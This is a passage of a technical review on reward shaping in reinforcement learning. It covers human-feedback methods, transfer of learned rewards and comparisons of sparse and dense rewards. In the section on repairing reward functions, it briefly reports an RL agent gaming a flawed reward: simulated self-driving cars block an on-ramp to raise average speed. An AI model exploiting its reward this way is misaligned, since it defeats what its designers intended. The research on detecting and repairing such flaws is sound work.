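### Feedback that goes straight to the choice of action

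A designer can also influence the agent's choices directly, without going through its value estimates. The best evidence for this comes from W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone's experiments with human trainers. In their system, TAMER, a person watches the agent and presses one button for approval and another for disapproval. A program learns to predict this feedback for each state and action, and the prediction, Ĥ(s, a), can help an ordinary reinforcement learner.

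In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) used Mountain Car to test eight ways of combining a trainer's feedback with the task's reward. Four were largely successful. Knox and Stone (2012) compared those four on two tasks in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*. The base learner was SARSA(λ), a relative of Q-learning that uses multi-step returns. On Mountain Car, they ran each method at least 40 times for 500 episodes, with feedback models from two trainers. On Cart Pole, runs lasted 150 episodes and used one model. A method fully succeeded if it beat both SARSA(λ) alone and a policy that followed only the feedback model, Ĥ, in total reward and final performance.

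| Method | Where the feedback enters (β is its weight) | Result on Cart Pole |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Adds βĤ(s, a) to the reward | No significant change from SARSA(λ) |
| Q augmentation | Adds βĤ(s, a) to the value estimate, both in updates and in choosing actions | Full success, but significantly behind the two methods below |
| Action biasing | Adds βĤ(s, a) to the value estimate only when choosing actions | Full success |
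| Control sharing | Takes the action with the highest Ĥ with probability β, up to 1 | Full success |

These results use the best weight found for each method. On Mountain Car, action biasing and control sharing again succeeded fully, while reward shaping and Q augmentation beat SARSA(λ) on both measures but beat the feedback-only policy only at the end of the run. The ranking was similar when Knox and Stone varied the weights. They concluded that "the more a technique directly affects action selection, the better it does", and that interfering with the value updates hurts performance.

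An earlier experiment showed this delay. Knox, Setapen and Stone (2011), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*, had two trainers step in for ten episodes, either at the start of learning or after 20 or 60 episodes. They compared reward shaping with action biasing across 120 sessions. Both methods improved the agent's driving at first. Within 50 episodes of the trainer leaving, however, the reward-shaping agents' performance collapsed and took about 100 episodes to recover, while the action-biasing agents had no such collapse.

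Knox and colleagues attribute the failure to the gradual spread of feedback through the value estimates, the same process that carries the bonus back along the chain. This shows that a reward can have one effect on behaviour at first and the opposite effect later. It is less clear how far the result applies to shaping in general, because a trainer who approves of a move has already considered where it leads, so adding up approval over all later moves counts the future twice. This sum can also favour long episodes, as repeated bonuses did in the corridor. Knox and Stone (2014) later found that removing the end of the episode reduced, and sometimes solved, the problems caused by mostly positive human reward. Part of the failure therefore probably came from the incentive to prolong episodes, not from the delay itself.

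The feedback in these experiments was not potential-based either. One of the eight methods in the 2010 comparison did turn Ĥ into a potential over states, but it had the least influence. Knox and Stone suspect that the trainers' feedback carried information about which action was better in a given state, but little about which states were better. A potential over states can't express the first kind of information directly. For this reason, *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wiewiora et al., 2003) extended potentials to state-action pairs, and Q augmentation is nearly equivalent to one of its methods.

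Action biasing works quickly because a human judgement of an action already includes its long-term effects, whereas an ordinary bonus does not. If the designer used the chain's bonus as an action bias, it would influence the choice in the tenth state but never the choice in the first. A reward in one state affects decisions in other states by spreading slowly through the value estimates.

### Treating feedback as a label

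Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, go further and interpret "right" and "wrong" as statements about the best policy, with no reward attached. Their method, Advise, assumes that each label is correct with probability C. If an action has received Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is a good action is

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

At C = 0.8, two "right" labels give an action a probability of 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 94 percent. The method multiplies the probabilities from the labels by those from the agent's own learning and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the agent has two actions and its own learning gives the labelled one a 30 percent probability, the two labels raise that to 87 percent at the next choice.

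Griffith and colleagues tested this with a simulated teacher on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. The table gives the reward over 300 episodes, scaled so that 0 is the result without feedback and 1 is the maximum.

| Method | Pac-Man, all labels right | Frogger, all labels right | Pac-Man, 55% right | Frogger, 55% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.77 | 0.45 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Action biasing | 0.58 | 0.16 | −0.33 | 0.05 |
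| Reward shaping | 0.54 | 0.11 | −0.47 | 0.00 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 | 0.07 | −2.87 | −0.32 |

Advise did best when the labels were perfect, and it did little harm when they were nearly random. But it had an advantage because it was given the true value of C, while the other methods kept settings tuned for perfect labels. When half the moves were labelled and 80 percent of the labels were right, action biasing scored 0.25 on Pac-Man and Advise scored 0.13.

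The table also complicates Knox and Stone's rule. Control sharing acts only on the choice of action, yet it did worse than reward shaping in all eight experiments, including the four not listed here. Action biasing did better than reward shaping each time, but often only slightly. Acting directly on the agent's choices makes feedback take effect sooner, which is a drawback when the feedback is bad. Counting labels also turns them into values, as a reviewer for NIPS, which published the paper, objected. But these values affect the next choice without first passing through a chain of updates.

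### Rewards that change during training

Designers often revise a shaping reward as the agent learns, for example by fading it out or updating it as they collect more feedback. Bahrpeyma compares twelve families of adaptive methods and points out that the classical guarantee applies to potentials that stay fixed.

A changing potential can still leave the best policy unchanged, but the shaping rewards cancel only if the potential subtracted when the agent leaves a state equals the potential added when it entered. Suppose the agent enters a state with potential 10, and the designer lowers this to 0 before the agent leaves. If F uses only the latest potential, it subtracts nothing when the agent leaves, so the agent keeps the bonus. This could happen regularly with a potential that rewards novelty, since novelty falls with each visit. The agent would then gain reward by visiting states unrelated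 to the task. Subtracting the original 10 removes this gain. Müller and Kudenko cite an earlier proof that changing potentials preserve policy invariance, although they do not preserve the equivalence with starting values.

Bonuses outside the potential-based family are not guaranteed to preserve the best policy, and revising them does not add that guarantee. Fading them out eventually helps, because only the task's own reward remains. In their 2010 experiments, Knox and Stone multiplied the bonus's weight by 0.98 after each episode, which leaves 13 percent of it after 100 episodes. But a policy frozen before the bonus has faded may still reflect it. Bahrpeyma lists no theorem guaranteeing that the best policy is preserved when another learning process chooses the weights.

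A revision that leaves the best policy unchanged can still disrupt an agent for a while. In the five-cell corridor at γ = 0.9, a fully trained Q-learner with a learning rate of 1 has estimates of 1 for "down" and 0.81 for "up" in the cell beside the goal. The designer then introduces potential-based shaping, with Φ equal to the best values. The next time the agent enters the goal, it receives 1 − 1 = 0, and its estimate for "down" drops to 0. The estimate for "up" is still 0.81, so on its next visit the agent moves away from the goal, and it keeps doing so until that estimate has fallen as well. Müller and Kudenko warn of this kind of mismatch between new potentials and old estimates, and Bahrpeyma describes the relationship between the speed of revision and the stability of learning as unresolved.

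### The longer delay of sparse rewards

Shaping can cause delay, but it exists to reduce the longer delay of a sparse reward, from which the agent learns nothing until it finds the goal by chance. Wiewiora cites results showing that when the initial estimates are too low, just finding the goal can take time that grows exponentially with the number of states and actions. With optimistic estimates and predictable dynamics, the time grows only polynomially. A potential acts as a set of initial estimates, so a good one can greatly shorten the search.

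This is a good reply if the alternative is to train on the sparse reward, but a much weaker one if the designer wants a trained agent to change its behaviour immediately. Bhagat and colleagues' mining robot is an example, because the places where its second model needs data keep changing. If the target moves every 50 episodes and the agent takes 100 to adjust, its behaviour will always be out of date. Changing an input to the policy avoids this delay if the policy has already learned to use that input.

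Delay also matters when the environment changes and the agent has to relearn. Suppose one Q-learner trained with potential-based shaping and another without, and both learned the correct value of every action in every state. Their estimates then differ by exactly the potential Φ(s), so by Wiewiora's theorem they will make the same updates from the same experiences and recover at the same speed, however the dynamics change.

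Real agents rarely learn about every state, and the potential still serves as a first guess of the value of states they have seldom visited. If a blocked path forces the agent into those states, a potential that correctly measures the distance to the goal will help it find a way round, while an outdated one will slow it down.

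## Experiments that retrain on the same reward in a changed environment

In a retraining test, a new policy learns from the old reward in a changed environment. If it scores low on the task metric, the reward function may be brittle, but the changed task may also be harder, or the learning algorithm may have failed. Good experiments therefore train another policy on the task's true reward in the same environment, which shows what score was attainable. Running the old policy there without further learning shows whether retraining improved the score.

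Some experiments restart training in the same environment. This is a weaker test than changing the environment, but a reward that cannot train a second policy in the original environment is unlikely to train one in a different environment.

### The transfer experiments of Fu and colleagues

Fu and colleagues trained an expert policy on a true reward, hid that reward, and tried to infer it from the expert's demonstrations. Their algorithm, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), alternates between two steps. A classifier learns to tell the expert's moves from those of the current policy, and the policy then trains on a reward that is higher for moves the classifier takes for the expert's. The classifier is built around the sum

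g + γh(s′) − h(s),

where g and h are learned functions. The h terms have the form of potential-based shaping, so they can absorb shaping that would otherwise end up in g, the learned reward. Fu and colleagues compared a version in which g depends only on the state with one in which it can also depend on the action.

Fu and colleagues' smallest test used randomly generated tasks with 16 states and four actions, where the agent earned a reward of 1 for acting in one particular state and 0 in all others. The state-only version recovered the true reward up to a constant. The state-action version recovered the actions' advantages, as the theory predicts. They then sampled new dynamics and computed a policy from each learned reward. The state-only reward gave an optimal policy, while the state-action reward gave one only slightly better than choosing at random.

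The other two tests were physical simulations. In one, a point mass had to reach a goal in a small maze, and the way round the wall moved from the left side to the right. In the other, a four-legged robot called the ant had learned to run forwards, and Fu and colleagues disabled and shrank its two front legs. The table gives average scores over five runs, and higher is better.

| What Fu and colleagues carried over | Maze with moved wall | Ant with two legs disabled |
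|---|---|---|
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL, state-action reward | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| Copied policy, no retraining | −29.9 | −58.8 |

The two AIRL rows are the most useful to compare. In the maze, retraining on the state-action reward did no better than copying the old policy, because both favoured the old route, which the wall now blocked. The state-only reward did nearly as well as the true one. On the ant, the state-only reward produced a new gait. The robot turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, whereas the original expert had run sideways. Fu and colleagues' description of their state-only results as "optimal or near-optimal" is fair for the maze but not for the ant, where the score was only 41 percent of that achieved with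 the true reward.

GAN-GCL is a related method that evaluates whole trajectories instead of single moves. It failed with both kinds of reward, but this is weak evidence about the effect of shaping, because the method also learned poorly when the environment stayed the same. It scored 460.6 on the undamaged ant, compared with 1,537.9 for the expert.

### Learning a reward from several environments

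Demonstrations from several environments can also make a learned reward less ambiguous. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) tested this on random tasks with 20 states, five actions and rewards that could depend on the action. Each method received 100 demonstrations, from either one or several of ten training environments. Villin and colleagues then measured how far the resulting policies fell short of the best possible return in the worst of 1,000 unseen environments. The table shows this shortfall multiplied by 100, so lower is better.

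| What the method learned | Training environments evenly different | Training environments unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copied policy from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| One policy imitating experts in several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Reward from all environments in rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward from environments chosen as most informative | 2.86 | 12.63 |

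When researchers learned a reward in one environment and optimised a new policy on it for every test environment, the new policies did worse than a copied policy. Rewards transferred better than policies, as they are often said to, only when the demonstrations came from several environments. When the training environments differed unevenly, the algorithm's choice of environments also mattered.

In a further test with 100 random mazes, the algorithm often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The simulated expert acted partly at random, and when it couldn't reach a goal, it made all moves equally often. This showed that every square it could reach had the same reward, which ruled out a stored bonus for particular moves. With mazes chosen this way, the algorithm needed 20 demonstrations to match the result of rotating through the mazes with 100 demonstrations.

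Gui and Doshi (2025), in *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, also use at least two training environments. They learn from ants with different pairs of legs disabled, look for features the ants share, such as the movement of the torso, and retrain on an ant with another pair disabled. They report that the learned rewards produced the right behaviour on that ant. They also criticise Fu and colleagues' claims about transfer for lacking theoretical guarantees. This is too harsh, since Theorem 5.1 in Fu and colleagues' paper is such a guarantee, though it requires a true reward that depends only on the state.

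Errors in estimating a reward carry over to a new environment even when the reward is of a suitable kind. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a researcher learns the reward first and then treats it as fixed, a small error from the first environment causes a proportional error in the values for the second. Solving the equations for both environments together cancels the proportional part of this error. Experiments in a simulator of sepsis treatment agreed with the analysis.

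### Rewards that fail to train a second policy

A learned reward can fail even if the environment stays the same. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied rewards learned from preferences. A policy called the sampler produces short clips of behaviour, a labeller picks the better of two clips, and a reward model learns to predict the choice. The sampler then trains on the updated reward, and the cycle repeats. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of two clips, the model assumes that the labeller prefers the first with probability

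exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

The labels provide evidence only about states that appear in the clips. In these experiments, a program generated the labels from a known true reward, so McKinney and colleagues could score every policy against that reward. They froze each learned reward and used it to train a new policy, called the relearner.

On Half-Cheetah, the simulated running robot, McKinney and colleagues varied how long the sampler trained between rounds of labelling, up to a total of 8 million steps, while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. For each setting they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each. Longer training produced better samplers but worse relearners. They suggest that a well-trained sampler runs well almost all the time, so the reward model learns little about the clumsy movements a new policy starts with. They did not see a significant effect of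 this kind in small grid tasks.

Relearners failed in another way in one of those tasks. The agent earns reward for staying in the inner of two rooms, so the sampler rarely visits the outer one, and a neural network reward model may by chance assign high rewards there. With a single network as the reward model, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns close to zero. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. They computed the relearners' policies directly in this task, so poor policy training cannot explain the failures.

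These results make any test that changes the environment harder to interpret, because a learned reward might have failed even without the change. Training a new policy from scratch in the old environment as well would control for this. Fu and colleagues' maze and ant results do not include this control, so training from scratch may account for some of the state-action reward's failure.

### Rewards based on the wrong features

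In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) examined what learned rewards depend on. They trained neural networks to predict the true reward directly, which should be easier than learning from human judgements. In one task, the agent earned 1 for reaching a green block in either the top-left or the bottom-right corner of a grid. The agent covers the block on reaching it, and the network had apparently learned to output 1 whenever no block was visible. Its output was close to 1 when Michaud and colleagues removed the block from the image, and close to 0 when they showed two blocks with the agent on one of them.

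In a grid with two goals, policies trained on this learned reward did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward. The learned reward's outputs were very different there, about 0 at a goal and slightly below 0 elsewhere, but reaching a goal still gave a higher reward than staying away. Michaud and colleagues write that the learned reward would fail if the grid contained an object that made all the goal blocks disappear when the agent touched it, because the agent would be trained to go to that object.

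Michaud and colleagues found a similar shortcut in the Atari game Seaquest, where the learned reward depended mainly on the score display. The display changes as soon as the player scores, so the network could predict the reward without learning much about the game. In Breakout the display updates one step late, and the network relied on the ball instead. They then trained policies with and without the display.

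| Game | Return with true reward | Return with learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest, score visible | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest, score hidden | 934 | 540 |
| Breakout, score visible | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout, score hidden | 258.5 | 90.1 |

Hiding the score in Seaquest made the learned reward much noisier, but the return fell by only 24 percent. It fell by 47 percent when agents were trained on the true reward, which hadn't changed. The learned reward alone therefore can't explain the drop, which may partly reflect differences between training runs. *GIFT* (2026) raises a similar concern about robots, whose learned rewards may respond unpredictably to objects missing from the demonstrations. Michaud and colleagues' results suggest that an odd response matters only if it changes which behaviour earns the most reward.

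### A hand-written reward with a learned correction

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) adds a learned correction to a flawed, hand-written reward. In a traffic simulator, for example, the hand-written reward is the average speed of all vehicles, and self-driving cars learn to block an on-ramp so that slower traffic cannot join the motorway. The method trains a policy on the current corrected reward, then collects a preference between a run of that policy and a run of a reference policy. If the hand-written reward already ranks the two runs correctly, the method keeps the correction close to zero. If the ranking is wrong, the method favours lowering the reward of the worse run over raising that of the better one.

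After reading McKinney and colleagues' work, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues checked whether the repaired rewards could train new policies. They used simulators of traffic, pandemic policy and insulin treatment for diabetes, with three random seeds for each. The new policies were close to optimal in all three. When training continued well beyond the number of steps used during the repair, performance held up or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually deteriorated in the diabetes task. The researchers therefore recommend training new policies for about as long as policies were trained during the repair.

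This is more encouraging than the Half-Cheetah results, and the rewards are partly hand-written. But only the seed and the length of training changed, so the diabetes result shows a poor match between a reward and a training procedure, like the overfitting that Booth and colleagues describe. The experiment also does not establish whether the hand-written part of the reward or the correction caused the mismatch.

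### Comparing rewards without training a policy

Retraining takes a lot of compute, and a poor result could come from errors in the reward or errors in learning. Comparing two reward functions directly would be more convenient, but subtracting one from the other is not enough, because potential-based shaping can change every reward value without changing the best policy.

EPIC, a method that Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2021, removes the shaping first. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, give its standard form of a reward R as

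C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where E is the average over random states S and S′ and a random action A. Suppose a designer adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to R, and let m be the average potential. The three terms in the brackets then change by γ²m − γΦ(s′), by Φ(s) − γm and by γm − γ²m. These changes add up to Φ(s) − γΦ(s′), which exactly cancels the shaping.

EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms and defines the distance as

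√((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.5 for a correlation of 0.5, and 1 for a correlation of -1. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change the distance.

The averages in EPIC include transitions that may never occur. Nyanhongo and colleagues point out that a 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 combinations of starting state, action and next state, but an agent that moves one square at a time can produce fewer than 400. If the researcher has only recorded rewards, the rewards for the other transitions are missing, and EPIC no longer cancels the shaping reliably. An alternative called DARD concentrates on more realistic transitions, but missing data still affect it strongly. Another family of distances, STARC, bounds how much return an agent could lose by using a wrong reward, but its best versions need value functions,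 which take much more computation.

Nyanhongo and colleagues' own distance, SRRD, adds further averages to the standard form so that it works better on small and uneven samples. In tests ranging from small grids to StarCraft II, SRRD gave smaller distances than the earlier methods between rewards inferred from the same agent, and larger distances between rewards inferred from different agents.

Better handling of sparse samples makes these comparisons practical, but it doesn't show how a reward will behave under new dynamics. At the junction discussed earlier, the stored reward r̂(s, a) and the recomputed reward r + F(s, s′) differ only on transitions that occur only after the exits are swapped, so any distance computed from data collected before the swap is zero.

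### From learned rewards to hand-written ones

Nearly all the rewards in these experiments came from demonstrations, preferences or a network's predictions, whereas Bhagat and colleagues criticize reward shaping in general. Hand-written shaping usually avoids two of the causes of failure, stored shaping and gaps in the training data, but it can easily rely on the wrong feature. In Fu and colleagues' maze, for example, a designer might give the agent a one-off bonus for passing the left end of the wall. If the opening then moves to the right, a large enough bonus will make a retrained agent take an unnecessary detour to the left.

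Some experiments use hand-written rewards but test other things. McKinney and colleagues cite experiments by Alexander Pan and colleagues in which larger policy networks, trained in the same environment, sometimes earned more of a hand-designed reward while doing worse on the true one. *RoboScape-R* (2025) compares several rewards for a robot arm that moves vegetables onto a plate. In a new scene, a hand-written reward still gave sensible scores to a successful run, but the policy trained with it sometimes failed to lower the gripper and put the object down. Since the reward function still worked there, the weakness lay in the policy or its training.

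*Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses shaping to make policies more robust, adjusting it according to how well policies perform in validation environments with slightly different dynamics. In simulated robot tasks, the resulting policies did as well in unseen test environments as in training, while a standard algorithm's policies did significantly worse. However, the experiment tests policies rather than rewards, and the method selects rewards for the same robustness that the experiment measures.

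Fu and colleagues did not test hand-written shaping, but a direct test in their maze would be easy to run. One agent would train on the true reward alone, a second on the true reward plus a potential based on distance to the goal, and a third on the true reward plus the bonus for passing the wall on the left. All three would then retrain after the wall moved. The invariance theorem predicts that the first two would have the same best route, and that the third would take the detour only if the bonus outweighed the reward lost to the delay.

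## Experiments that compare shaped and sparse rewards

Researchers can test the criticism of shaping directly by training some agents on a sparse reward and others on a shaped one, then comparing them on the task metric. Agents trained on shaped rewards have done worse in several such experiments and better in others.

If agents trained with shaped rewards do worse, the frequent feedback itself may have harmed learning. The shaped reward may instead measure progress badly and so reinforce the wrong behaviour. The agents may also have trained in too narrow a range of situations, which can hurt them whatever their reward. Few of the experiments separate these explanations, and few change the environment after training.

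### Closeness and progress

Many dense rewards penalize the agent at every step for its distance from the goal. Unlike the rewards for changes in distance used in potential-based shaping, these penalties don't cancel out, so they can change which route is best.

Suppose an agent starts 4 metres from a goal behind a wall. One route takes ten steps, with distances to the goal of 5, 6, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 metres after each step. Another takes twelve steps but stays closer to the goal, at 4 metres once, 3 metres eight times, and then 2, 1 and 0. The distances add up to 39 on the ten-step route and 31 on the twelve-step route, so an agent penalised for its distance after each step prefers the twelve-step route. Undiscounted potential-based shaping, with negative distance as the potential, adds 4 to the total reward on both routes, so the agent's preference depends only on the task's own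 reward.

In *Ecological Reinforcement Learning*, Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues (2020) used a distance penalty of this kind in small grid worlds. In one task, agents received a reward of 100 for collecting wood and metal and combining them into an axe. Some agents also lost 0.01 times the distance to the next subgoal at each step and gained 1 for picking up a resource. Others had a "one-time" reward, which gave 1 for picking up a resource and subtracted 100 for dropping it. Neither reward is potential-based. The remaining agents had little or no extra reward but trained in an easier version of the environment, for example with resources close by at first, which Co-Reyes and colleagues call environment shaping. They tested all the agents in the original environment.

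When the researchers added walls to the axe-making task, environment shaping did best. If the environment never reset during training, agents with the distance penalty got stuck in the corners of the grid. These agents had trained with the walls in place, so the result shows that distance can be a poor guide in a maze even when the environment hasn't changed.

The trapped agents had probably failed to discover how much an axe was worth. Until an agent has made one, it learns mostly from the distance penalty, which discourages it from backing away from a wall. The penalty probably did not make staying in a corner the best policy. The researchers' grids measured 8 by 8 squares, so on an open grid a subgoal was at most 14 moves away and the penalty at most 0.14 per step. At that rate, a 20-step detour reduces the total reward by 2.8, while making an axe adds 100.

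The lack of resets also mattered. With resets, agents moved around the grid more evenly under every kind of shaping, although environment shaping still performed best, and by a larger margin. In a salad-making task without resets, agents with only the sparse reward also got stuck in corners and solved none of the test tasks. In the maze, agents given the one-time reward did not get trapped.

Co-Reyes and colleagues attribute other odd behaviour to biased rewards. One agent trained on the one-time reward kept picking up the metal and dropping it. But that reward subtracts 100 for each drop, so the agent couldn't gain from doing this, and unfinished learning is a better explanation.

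### Learning faster and ending worse

*Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vasan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares three rewards on Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm that has to bring its fingertip to a target.

| Reward | Paid at each step | End of the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding | 1 inside the target, otherwise minus the distance to it | After 1,000 steps |
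| Contact | 1 inside the target, otherwise 0 | After 1,000 steps |
| Minimum-time | −1 | When the fingertip reaches the target and almost stops |

The guiding reward is dense but not potential-based. Vasan and colleagues trained 30 agents on each reward with the same algorithm and settings, and tested them without changing the environment. The guiding agents learned fastest and the minimum-time agents slowest. But by the end of training, the minimum-time agents reached the target about three times as fast on an easy version of the task and twice as fast on a hard version with a smaller target. They also stayed inside the target longer.

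Even when scored on the guiding reward, the minimum-time agents matched the guiding agents on the easy version and beat them on the hard one, so the guiding agents had not learned to maximise their own reward. A wrong measure of progress can't explain this, because agents trained on a reward that favoured the wrong behaviour should have scored well on that reward and badly on the task.

Reward density also explains little of the gap. The contact reward is sparse, but agents trained on it still did worse than the minimum-time agents. Scored on the contact reward, they did about as well as the guiding agents or slightly better. The guiding and contact rewards share a fixed episode length, so the minimum-time agents' advantage may come from how their episodes end. If an agent takes 50 steps to reach the target, the minimum-time rule lets it practise 20 approaches in 1,000 steps. With a fixed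 episode length of 1,000 steps, it practises one approach and spends the rest staying still. The minimum-time rule also requires the arm to slow down, which helps it stay on the target.

Sparse rewards worked here because the agents could find the target by chance. Vasan and colleagues found that learning went better when the untrained policy hit the target more often, and that the time limit for each attempt strongly affected how often it did. For similar tasks on four real robots, they chose time limits that gave at least 10 hits in 20,000 steps. The robots then learned from camera images within two to three hours.

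Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, also favour sparse rewards. Their method relabels a failed attempt as a success at whatever it did achieve. They report that a simulated robot arm trained this way to push, slide and lift objects did better with sparse rewards than with shaped ones. They suggest that shaped rewards often compromise on what the designer cares about, such as whether the task succeeds. *ARCHER* (2018), a follow-up that changes how much reward the relabelled attempts receive, improved on the original method under a shaped reward, but its final performance was still lower with that reward than with the others tested.

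Relabelling gives the agent successes to learn from even when it never reaches the original goal, so these experiments are weak evidence about sparse rewards used alone. Andrychowicz and colleagues tested relabelling on a puzzle in which the agent flips one bit at a time to turn a string of bits into a target string. With a sparse reward, a standard algorithm solved the puzzle for strings of up to 13 bits. Adding relabelling raised the limit to 50 bits, a length with about 10¹⁵ possible strings.

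They note that a shaped reward also solves the puzzle. It penalizes the agent at each step by the squared distance to the target, which equals the number of wrong bits. This reward is not potential-based, but every correct flip lowers the penalty by 1, and the agent never has to move away from the target in order to reach it. A dense reward can therefore work well if it measures progress correctly.

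Andrychowicz and colleagues also ran their policies on a physical robot without further training, and the policies performed well. They had trained these policies with sparse rewards, so the test does not compare sparse rewards with shaped ones.

### Credit for partial matches

*A Reminder of its Brittleness* (Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn, 2023) studies language reward shaping, which gives the agent a bonus reward when a model classifies its behaviour as matching a written instruction. The experiments used three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very sparse rewards. The environment did not change between training and testing.

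PPO, a standard algorithm, struggled in all three rooms. The language bonus helped it find solutions, though its success rates were modest. Agents with the bonus still learned more slowly than agents that explored well without it. Huang and colleagues conclude that the earlier successes of language shaping were due in large part to weak baselines. The "brittleness" in their title refers to these findings, not to policies that fail in a new environment. The stronger agents did not rely on the game's sparse reward alone, because their exploration method also added reward for reaching unfamiliar states.

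Huang and colleagues blame the slowdown on partial matches. For example, the instruction "cut down the tree" specifies both an action and an object. An agent that cuts something else satisfies half of the instruction, and a model trained to output a smooth score is likely to give it a partial reward. The model may also reward the right steps in the wrong order.

They prove that, for actor-critic methods, the pull towards policies that finish the task is proportional to the difference between the return for finishing and the return for a partial match. If finishing earns 1 and a partial match earns 0.5, the pull is half as strong as it would be if partial matches earned nothing.

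This does not fit well with another part of the paper, which writes the bonus in potential-based form to show that the best policy stays the same. If the potential were set to zero at the end of each episode, the agent would lose its credit for a partial match. The proof therefore describes a bonus that the agent keeps. A truly potential-based bonus could still slow learning, as any misleading potential could.

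### A bonus for lifting the feet

Designers of walking robots often add a bonus for the time each foot spends in the air, so that the robot doesn't drag its feet. The bonus is not potential-based, because every stride earns it again even though the legs return to the same position. Zhuang, Yao and Zhao (2024), in *Humanoid Parkour Learning*, left out this bonus and trained a simulated humanoid robot on uneven ground, where it had to lift its feet to move at all. They compared this policy with one trained using the bonus, testing each ten times on ten types of obstacle. The table lists the types on which their results differed.

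| Obstacle | Success with the air-time bonus | Success with uneven ground instead |
|---|---|---|
| Hurdles | 20% | 100% |
| Waves | 30% | 100% |
| Gaps to leap | 50% | 80% |
| Platforms to jump onto | 80% | 90% |
| Stairs up | 90% | 100% |

Both policies succeeded every time on the other five types. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that the bonus conflicts with some of the tasks. This is plausible, since a robot rewarded for stepping a certain way has a reason to keep stepping that way at a hurdle. However, the two policies also differed in their training ground, and practice on uneven ground may make a robot better at obstacles in general. To separate the two effects, the researchers would also need to train one policy on uneven ground with the bonus and another on smooth ground without it.

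The more successful policy also had a dense reward. Its basic reward had 14 terms, for things such as speed, energy use and the distance between the feet, and Zhuang and colleagues added two more for parkour. Their results are therefore evidence against one particular shaping term, not against dense rewards in general.

The experiment also provides little evidence about how the policies perform in new environments. They did no further learning during the tests, but they had trained on hurdles 0.05 to 0.5 metres high and were tested on hurdles of 0.1 to 0.5 metres, so the low score on hurdles is a failure at a task the robot had practised.

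### Dense rewards and shifted cameras

In some experiments, a dense reward helped agents cope with a change in what they saw. In *SA-VLA*, Pan, Wan and colleagues (2026) started with a robot policy that had learned from demonstrations to turn camera images and written instructions into movements. They then fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning on simulated tasks in which they had moved the camera or changed the starting positions.

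Some policies received only a sparse reward for success. Others also received a dense reward for moving the gripper towards the object, then the object towards its destination, and finally the gripper away from the object. The dense reward was proportional to the change in distance since the previous step. It is therefore close to potential-based, although it omits the discount factor and uses a different distance in each phase.

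Policies fine-tuned with the dense reward succeeded on 83.0 percent of the shifted tasks, and those fine-tuned with the sparse reward succeeded on 77.5 percent. Pan and colleagues compare these figures with 81.0 percent for a policy without reinforcement learning, but that policy also lacked the extra spatial information that the others used. With that information, the policy scored 83.25 percent before any reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the sparse reward therefore lowered the success rate, while fine-tuning on the dense reward left it about the same. The averages come from only two random seeds.

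These policies had trained on the shifted tasks, so this experiment did not test frozen policies. Pan and colleagues also tested policies at intervals during training, using shifted tasks to which the policies had not adapted. Performance again improved faster and more smoothly with the dense reward. This is close to the frozen-policy comparison needed to judge the claim that shaping can produce policies that fail when the environment changes, and the result is the opposite of what the claim predicts. However, the shifts changed the robot's view and the starting positions, not how objects move.

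Luo, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning*, also moved a camera, but they trained new policies after each shift. A simulated robot arm had to touch a block whose position a neural network estimated from the camera image. The network had learned with the camera near its original position, so turning the camera made its estimates worse. The sparse reward was 1 for touching the block. The dense reward was

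1 − tanh(10d),

where d is the estimated distance in metres, with the full reward of 1 for any distance up to 3 centimetres. It is not potential-based, because it pays for being close at every step. Luo and colleagues also tried switching from the dense reward to the sparse one during training. The table gives success rates over 1,000 test episodes, averaged over three random seeds.

| Camera shift | Sparse reward | Dense reward, then sparse |
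|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 100% |
| 5 degrees | 50% | 100% |
| 10 degrees | 33% | 100% |

The dense reward alone also gave 100 percent with no shift. With the camera shifted, policies trained on it earned clearly more than the sparse-reward policies, but less than those trained on both. (Luo and colleagues measured this with a version of the dense reward based on the block's true position, which may favour policies trained on a dense reward.)

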